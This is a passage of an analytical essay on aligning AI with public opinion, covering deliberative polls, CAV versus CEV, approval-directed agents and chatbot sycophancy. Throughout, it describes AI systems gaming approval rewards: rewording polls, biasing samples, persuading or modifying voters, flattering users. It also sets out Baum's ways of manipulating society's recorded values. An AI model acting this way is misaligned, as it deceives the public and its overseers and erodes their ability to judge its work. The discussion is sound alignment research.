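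Fishkin and colleagues report that when earlier Deliberative Polls gave some people only the information, without the discussion, their opinions changed little or not at all. This suggests that discussion caused most of the change, though it may have done so by making people weigh arguments or by making them like each other. It also casts doubt on the simulations, which attribute large changes to knowledge. Perhaps well-informed people formed their opinions through years of arguing about politics. Their test scores would reflect that experience, but reading a briefing booklet can't replace it. Researchers who compared participants' answers before and after other public deliberations also found that people generally don't notice changes in their own opinions unless the changes are drastic. This suggests that many participants didn't consciously reconsider the question, since people who do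 can usually say so.

*Beyond Polarization*, a January 2026 study of Deliberative Polling, gives some support to the more favourable reading. It links changes of opinion to the quality of the arguments people heard, and suggests that participants selectively take up well-reasoned ones. The link varies with how quality is defined, and a correlation can't establish that the reasoning caused the change. Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, note that earlier studies conflict on whether people are more easily persuaded by speakers who share their identity. If they are, the same argument would produce different "considered" opinions depending on who was in the room.

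### What remains ten months later

The researchers questioned the Dallas participants again in July 2020. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combine each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue area | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
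| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The overall change was small partly because opinion moved right on the economy and left on other issues. On immigration, where opinion moved furthest, less than a third of the change remained. The control group also drifted a little, and compared with that group, there seems to be no lasting effect on policy opinions. There was still an effect on political engagement and on how people voted a year later.

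Fishkin and colleagues don't regard this as a failure. They want to know what the public thinks when the arguments are fresh, and they expect people to forget details and return to their usual friends and news sources. That is a sound reply for a government that wants advice on a bill, but an AI with lasting goals has to choose between the opinions people held for a weekend and the ones they held before and after it. People who have forgotten an argument haven't rejected it, so their return to old views doesn't prove that the weekend misled them. A useful test would be to remind them of the arguments a year later, individually and at home. If they then returned to their Dallas opinions, the arguments would account for most of the original change; if not, being with the other participants probably mattered more.

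A weekend may also be too short for people to become informed, which Althaus thinks involves habits of thought and background knowledge that take much longer to acquire. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025), an analysis of 22 citizens' forums, found that participants reasoned significantly better where organisers combined group-building at the start with a long process.

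### What people expect of their own reflection

Some people think nothing they could learn would change their minds. In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) surveyed about a thousand online workers in the United States on moral questions, what might change their views, and how society should settle moral disagreements.

About 20% of respondents strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. Most of those who thought it was not immoral said they would not change their view if there were strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their mind about a moral belief in the next ten years.

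If respondents are right about themselves, their raw votes on such questions are already close to what they would want on reflection, at least where reflection means learning facts. But people may be poor at predicting how their views would change. The Republicans in Dallas would probably not have predicted their own change on refugees. The researchers also chose which facts to ask about and may have missed the ones that people's beliefs depend on. They tried to reduce this risk by collecting open-ended answers first and using the considerations respondents cared about most.

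The survey then described seven ways of making social policy: democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts, thinking for a long time, following world-class experts, maximising happiness, maximising consent, and asking friends and family. On average, people viewed all of them favourably. They liked the methods more when asked to imagine a future society where everyone was very intelligent, well educated and well meaning. Approval fell when people were told that a method reached the opposite of their own view, and fell further when the example was abortion, but it stayed positive for every method except asking friends and family.

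If people now want society to decide by some reflective procedure, an accurate summary of their present goals would include that wish, so CAV would lead part of the way to CEV. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe suggest that AI might win broader support by following a procedure than by adopting particular moral beliefs.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the survey is itself approval data. Almost anyone would approve of a society of brilliant and kind people who consider every perspective, and the researchers acknowledge that respondents tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Most respondents also expected the procedures to favour their own views. Those who expected this more tended to approve more, although the correlations were all below 0.5, so this can't explain all of the support. In a second survey, the researchers tried to overturn their findings with hostile wording.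 Support weakened when, for instance, the decision-makers held moral or political beliefs opposite to the respondent's, as some would in any real procedure.

### Predicting considered opinions with language models

Deliberation is slow and expensive, but a language model could be used to predict what people would conclude. It could read a person's answers and the arguments on both sides, then estimate the answer they would give after a month of study. Two recent papers suggest reasons for caution, though neither tests such predictions.

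*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares how language models and people allocate scarce resources such as organs. Models can appear to agree with people in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones. The paper also looks at indecision, and cites earlier work in which models were more decisive than people about moral dilemmas. A prediction would be most useful in contested cases, and a person's considered answer to some of them may be that they can't decide.

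A further problem with simulating a whole discussion is that the debate can change the verdict even when every participant is a language model and no human has reconsidered anything. In the experiments behind *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), language models rated how acceptable someone's decision in a moral dilemma was on a scale from 1 to 7, either alone or after a group discussion that aimed at consensus. After the discussion, each model gave its final score privately. The groups were more utilitarian, meaning they rated harms that produce a greater total benefit as more acceptable.

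A fair test would use a real Deliberative Poll. Before it begins, researchers could give the model each participant's first answers and the briefing materials, record its predictions, and compare them with the final answers. The questions would have to be new, so that the results couldn't be in the model's training data. Accuracy alone wouldn't show much, because most opinions don't move far. In Dallas, someone who predicted no change would have missed the average score in the five issue areas by only about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale. The model would have to do better than that, for small groups as well as for the average.

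A model that passed would have shown only that it can predict the effect of one weekend of reflection. To trust its predictions about longer reflection, researchers would need people who had studied an issue for months or years, and evidence that they still stood by their conclusions afterwards. There would be no answers to compare the model's predictions with for any kind of reflection that nobody has undergone.

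### When raw votes are a fair guide

Votes are most reliable on familiar matters with clear consequences. People who use a library every week know whether they want it to open on Sundays, and a briefing booklet is unlikely to change their minds. The same goes for many questions about chatbots, such as whether answers should be shorter, because users would notice if the result were a mistake. Votes are much less reliable when the effects are remote or technical, when a false belief is common, or when someone gains by spreading one. Most of the decisions that would matter for a very powerful AI are of this kind.

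The size of the majority matters too. If informing the public changes the total by 6.5 points on average, a 75% majority will usually survive, but a 52% majority may not. This favours a high threshold like the one Huang and colleagues used for their public constitution, at least 72% support in each opinion group. But opinion can shift by much more than the average, as it did with the bypass, which lost half its support because of one mistaken belief about who would pay.

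Organisers can look for such exceptions without running a full deliberation. They can split the sample at random and give each half an opposite wording of the question, check whether knowledgeable people answer differently from others of similar background, and ask supporters whether they would still approve if a particular belief turned out to be false. The raw vote is probably a fair guide if the answers hardly change under these tests, but if they change a great deal, the question is worth deliberating in full.

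Goertzel's reply is that CAV is meant to summarise the goals people have now, not the ones they would have on reflection. The Republicans who arrived in Dallas wanting fewer refugees did hold that goal, and a record of it isn't defective just because a weekend of discussion would have changed their minds. On this view, the gap counts against approval data only for someone who shares CEV's aim. Konya and colleagues take a position in between. Following Thomas Hobbes, they define a person's will as the final deliberate judgment that determines what they do, which requires some thought before the vote but no idealised thinker.

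The reply is right about reflection, but it doesn't justify the whole gap. CAV also favours beliefs backed by good evidence, so the mistake about who pays for the bypass is a problem on Goertzel's own terms. Wording is a problem for everyone. When 72% choose a programme under one description and 22% under another, an AI can't tell what people want now from a poll that uses only one of them, let alone what they would want on reflection.

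## What happens when an AI is trained to win approval

Honest mistakes and careless wording can distort a poll, and developers who reward an AI for raising approval also give it a reason to change the result deliberately. Suppose an AI manages a town's plans for a bypass and gets a reward for every point the plan gains in a monthly poll. It could move the road further from people's houses, which would be a real improvement. It could also run an advertising campaign, reword the question, or have the pollsters ring mostly people who live far from the route. All four raise the figure, and nobody could tell from the figure alone which one the AI had chosen.

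Moving the road may well be the most expensive of the four ways to win approval, while rewording the question costs almost nothing. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same programme in two ways, support differed by 50 percentage points. A measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

CAV has the same weakness if an AI is rewarded for its CAV score, because the AI can improve the score by changing people's views as well as by choosing gobs closer to those views. In the town where three people want both a library and a swimming pool and two want neither, if we count only disagreements about the two facilities, the best plan is to build both. This leaves a total distance of 4, because each of the two opponents disagrees about both facilities. If the AI persuades the opponents to want both, the total falls to 0, which no choice of plan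 alone could achieve. Using only opinions recorded before the AI started work would remove this incentive. But Goertzel wanted CAV to evolve along with humanity, and an AI limited to those opinions would keep acting on them after people's views had changed.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

An early dispute about this concerned happiness instead of votes. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) argued that laws like Isaac Asimov's would not make a powerful AI safe, because laws are ambiguous and a super-intelligent AI would look for loopholes. He wanted to give the AI emotions instead. Developers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines learned into more powerful ones as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever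 behaviour produced it. Hibbard foresaw that an AI that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so he took as his model a mother who values each child and attends to the one who most needs her.

Yudkowsky objected that a drug that made everyone euphoric, or vast numbers of tiny mannequins, would meet such a machine's goal. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes this early version of the objection (SIAI was MIRI's former name). In the quoted passage, Yudkowsky also warns that the AI would appear to work in tests for as long as it lacked the power to replace people. In his 2004 essay, he replaced the mannequins with tiny smiley faces that fill the solar system.

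Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, replied that this example assumes a superintelligence that, unlike ordinary people, can't tell humans from dolls and drawings. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky was inconsistent in denying that Hibbard's system could recognise human emotions. Yudkowsky's essay describes a CEV system that changes its rules when people scream, which assumes that the system can recognise such emotions.

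In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from deciding which of them counts as a "smile". Suppose developers train an AI on photographs, marking three smiles "yes" and various frowns, cats, boats and cars "no". When the AI later encounters a molecular smiley face, it can easily distinguish it from a human face, but the rules "smiling people" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all its training examples. So do a great many other rules, because a rule can mark each of the 2^65,536 possible black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels "yes" or "no".

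The danger is smaller than that number suggests, because learning systems don't choose at random among the rules that fit. Today's language models can explain why a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person, so I think Hibbard was right that a capable AI would know the difference. But Yudkowsky was right that knowing the difference doesn't determine what the AI pursues, just as a fraudster can know a satisfied customer from a forged review and still forge reviews. Yudkowsky added that even if the AI's reward depended on real human smiles, a powerful AI could get them by wiring people's faces into a permanent grin.

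Hibbard (2012) later gave a better objection to his own proposal in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He accepts that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy, and calls the smiley-face argument moot. Even if the AI never confused drawings with people and recognised human satisfaction perfectly, lowering people's standards could still be easier than meeting them.

In 2004, Hibbard tried to improve the proposal by letting people's expressions of agreement shape the AI's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would then mass-produce whatever it classified as a person agreeing. A vote is also an expression of agreement, so an AI rewarded for votes would have the same incentive.

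### Treating approval as evidence

One remedy is to have the AI treat approval as evidence about what is good, instead of as the thing to maximise. Daniel Dewey proposed a "value learner" of this kind in a 2011 paper that Hibbard cites. It starts with a range of utility functions U₁, U₂ and so on, each a numerical description of what might be valuable, and gives each a probability. It revises the probabilities as it observes people, then chooses the action a with the highest expected value:

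EV(a) = P(U₁) · U₁(a) + P(U₂) · U₂(a) + …

A bribe wouldn't help the AI. Suppose it thinks the bypass is equally likely to be good or bad for the town, and that residents approve of 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. If they approve of the bypass, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%. If the AI pays them to approve, they will say yes whether the plan is good or bad, so their approval leaves the probability at 50%.

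This protection depends on the AI's beliefs about how votes relate to value. Those beliefs are harder to get right for persuasion than for bribery, because an argument can make a vote more or less informative depending on whether it is sound or misleading. Suppose the AI starts out 50% sure that a plan is good, and believes that residents who have heard its arguments approve of 95% of good plans and only 10% of bad ones. If they approve, it will be about 90% sure that the plan is good. But if its arguments are so persuasive that residents also approve of 90% of bad plans, it should be only about 51% sure.

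Training examples alone can't teach the AI the difference between "do what is good" and "do what gets a person to mark it as good", because both fit equally well whenever a person has marked an action as good. Developers must build the difference into the AI's starting assumptions. They must also supply the initial range of utility functions, and it is unclear how they could ensure it includes an adequate one.

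The designers of a value learner for a whole public must also decide whether votes are evidence of what people would want on reflection, as supporters of CEV would say, or of their present goals, as Goertzel would say. An AI that aims at whatever people value at the time has no reason to bribe them, but it may still have a reason to change their values, because people who want less are easier to serve. Even a value learner that works as intended might do things it expects people to reject, because it has concluded that their values support those things, which is what Goertzel feared from CEV.

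### Acting as an overseer would approve

Paul Christiano's design keeps approval as the standard but changes how the AI uses it. In *Approval directed agents*, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur uses the rating Hugh would give before the action has changed him. Hugh might approve of anything after being brainwashed, but he would rate the brainwashing very low beforehand, so Arthur wouldn't do it.

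Hugh seldom has to rate anything, because Arthur acts on predictions of Hugh's ratings. Christiano also expects the design's failures to be mild. If Hugh evaluates actions carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work, which Hugh can notice and correct, whereas an AI with the wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake.

The ratings need to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Christiano describes a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, though Arthur believes Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives across. Hugh can prevent this by rating a collapse 0, a safe crossing 1 and waiting 0.995. A poll that asks people only whether they approve is more like the all-or-nothing scheme, since a "no" counts the same whether the voter expects a nuisance or a catastrophe.

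Arthur is also limited by Hugh's understanding, because a brilliant chess move that Hugh can't appreciate will get a poor rating. Hugh will also overrate some bad actions, and a search for the highest rating tends to find them. Suppose many plans are equally good, and Hugh's rating of each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, he overrates his favourite of ten plans by about 1.5, his favourite of a thousand by 3.2, and his favourite of a million by 4.9. The overrating grows because Arthur has more plans to choose from, even though each rating is as accurate as before. Christiano hopes to reduce the problem by having Hugh's approval guide Arthur's internal reasoning as well, so that Arthur doesn't search for Hugh's errors. He considers it an open question whether anyone can build an intelligent agent that has no internal goals of its own.

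In 2026, a researcher who doubts that Christiano's methods for building such agents would work still defended the basic idea by comparing it to pride. Suppose Alex takes pride in his honesty and greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he is unlikely to trick Hugh into thinking him honest, even if he is sure he could get away with it, because he imagines Hugh disapproving of the trick while he is still considering it.

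The comparison makes it more plausible that a mind can work this way, but leaves two difficulties unsolved. An AI would consider far more plans than a person could inspect, so it would have to consult a learned model of Hugh, which may be wrong about unusual plans. Hugh also can't judge a plan that relies on physics he has never heard of, so an AI that waited for his informed approval might be unable to do the scientific work people wanted it for.

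### A whole public as overseer

Hugh has every reason to reject a plan to brainwash him, but a divided public may not protect all its members in this way. The 60% who like the bypass might approve of the AI manipulating the other 40%, or of leaving them out of future polls. Relying on present opinion therefore protects a majority from manipulation much better than it protects a minority.

Adding voters doesn't stop the public from overrating bad plans, either, if voters share some of their errors. Suppose a million voters rate a million equally good plans, and any two voters' errors have a correlation of 0.1. On average, the public will overrate its favourite plan by about 1.5, as much as Hugh alone overrates his favourite of ten plans. If the errors were independent, the figure would be about 0.005.

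Christiano's requirement that the overseer consider each action "at length" is also harder to meet when the overseer is a whole public. He prefers a few hours of thought under normal conditions to a very long reflection, which might change the overseer's priorities in strange ways. The AI would need to predict what millions of people would say about each action after a few hours of thought, even though most of them have never heard of such actions, and no ordinary poll could check those predictions.

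### Flattery in chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in small trials seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

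The company's explanation is plausible, but several things changed at once, so this one incident can't isolate the effect of the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mostly observational. Researchers have found that some kinds of flattery increase after training on human preferences, but it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

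A slight preference among users can become a strong habit in a chatbot trained on their approval, even when their votes are split almost evenly. If users prefer a flattering answer to a frank one 55% of the time, the standard reward model scores the flattering answer about 0.2 higher. If developers then train the chatbot fully on this reward, with a penalty of strength β for departing from the original model, the odds of a flattering answer increase by a factor of e^(0.2/β). A chatbot that originally flattered users 20% of the time would do so about 65% of the time with β = 0.1, and 93% of the time with β = 0.05.

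Users do seem to have such a preference. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than human advisers did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster in the sample to be in the wrong, but the models said that the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. Reddit's verdicts reflect largely American norms and are not moral facts, so some of these disagreements may be reasonable. But the models also endorsed 47% of statements describing potentially harmful conduct, such as deception and irresponsibility.

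In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about one point higher for being in the right and about half a point lower for willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who chose the chatbot with more approval would choose the one that left people less willing to repair the relationship.

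The flattering chatbot affected both the ratings and the people who gave them. If Fred asked it about Steve, it might tell him that his anger made sense. Fred would then want to harm Steve even more, and he would think highly of the chatbot. A later survey of his goals would record that wish as his own.

### AI systems that persuade better than experts

An AI trained to win votes can also argue for them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test whether AI systems are more persuasive than skilled humans. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

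The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare for an average of eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The AI systems beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2. In a separate experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

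Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. In a town where 40% support a plan and 60% oppose it, an AI that converted opponents at that rate and lost no supporters would raise approval to about 69%. Human persuaders could also produce a majority at their rates, but they would need to spend a quarter of an hour with every resident, while an AI could talk to all of them on the same evening. The effect might fade, as much of the change did after the Dallas weekend, but an AI with access to the poll's date could hold its conversations shortly before it.

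Some of this persuasion may be legitimate. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information, and the systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from supplying a lot of it quickly. They averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. People who change their minds after learning relevant facts have moved closer to what they would want on reflection. But the participants heard one side of the case from a system whose task was to convince them, whereas a Deliberative Poll would have given them both sides. We also can't tell from the number of claims the system made how many were true or what it left out.

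### Manipulation by people

People might also try to change the result, because anyone who can alter the public's recorded values can influence a powerful AI that takes its goals from the public. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) classifies the ways of doing this by what people change and when they change it.

| What people change | While designing the system | Once it is running |
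|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Give a say only to allies | Kill rivals, or stop them from taking part |
| What values the system records | Ask loaded questions | Spread propaganda, or forcibly assimilate rivals |
| How the system combines views | Gerrymander | No separate category: Baum treats this as a change of design |

Gerrymandering can change the result of a vote without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose four of nine residents support a plan, and a designer divides the residents into three districts of three. If two districts each contain two supporters, the plan wins two districts to one, although most residents oppose it. Splitting a Polis opinion group in two can reverse a ranking in a similar way.

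Designers may be able to get the result they want without doing anything obviously wrong. There are several ethically defensible ways to decide whom to count and how to count them, and Baum points out that a designer could work out which one gives their preferred result, then defend it on principle. Outsiders would find this hard to detect. They could also influence the design themselves by hacking the system or deceiving its builders.

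Baum argues that if a very powerful AI followed the values of everyone alive, the stakes could tempt people to kill others to change the average, far-fetched as that sounds. One country might build such an AI while a rival spends its money on weapons. The rival could then make the AI follow its own values by killing the first country's population. Past violence already affects the average that an AI would get by surveying only the living. Without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, many more people would probably hold their values today, which tend to give more weight to nature and future generations.

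### Defences and their costs

Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes society's combined values in a way the person taking it prefers. This includes honest argument and teaching ethics as well as disinformation, so a ban on all manipulation would be absurd. Telling good influence from bad requires a standard, which can't come from the votes because it helps determine which votes to trust.

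He suggests three tests. A manipulation may be bad because society's existing procedures forbid it, because it makes the system worse at counting, measuring or combining views, or because it is wrong on independent ethical grounds. The second test alone is too weak, because killing some adults doesn't break a rule to count all living adults. A society can outlaw killing through its normal procedures, but a dictatorship might not have any, and then only the third test would condemn it.

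Designers could therefore set some ethical limits that no vote could change, or have the AI promote happiness directly instead of combining people's values. Baum also considers a hybrid, in which the AI follows society's views except where this would greatly reduce total happiness. These designs reduce what anyone can gain by manipulating opinion, but designers impose more of their own ethics, which consulting the public was supposed to prevent. Happiness can also be manipulated, as Hibbard found, and Baum notes that someone could alter beings' capacity for experience.

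Extrapolating people's wishes, as CEV would, might undo the effects of propaganda, since people who knew more would see through some of it. But whoever controls the extrapolation would have more to manipulate, and the public would find the result harder to check than a vote count.

A simpler precaution is to have an independent body write the poll questions, draw the sample and keep the results out of the AI's training, using them only to judge its work. This would make it harder for the AI to learn which tricks raise approval, but its developers would lose feedback that also helps make it useful. They might also restore the incentive to win approval by keeping whichever version of the AI scores best.

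Developers could also limit the length and speed of the AI's messages to voters. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to messages of about 51 words, sent after about 92 seconds, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the unrestricted version. But the limit would also slow down people who wanted a full explanation of the bypass. And an AI that was only as persuasive as a champion debater could still speak to the whole town at once.
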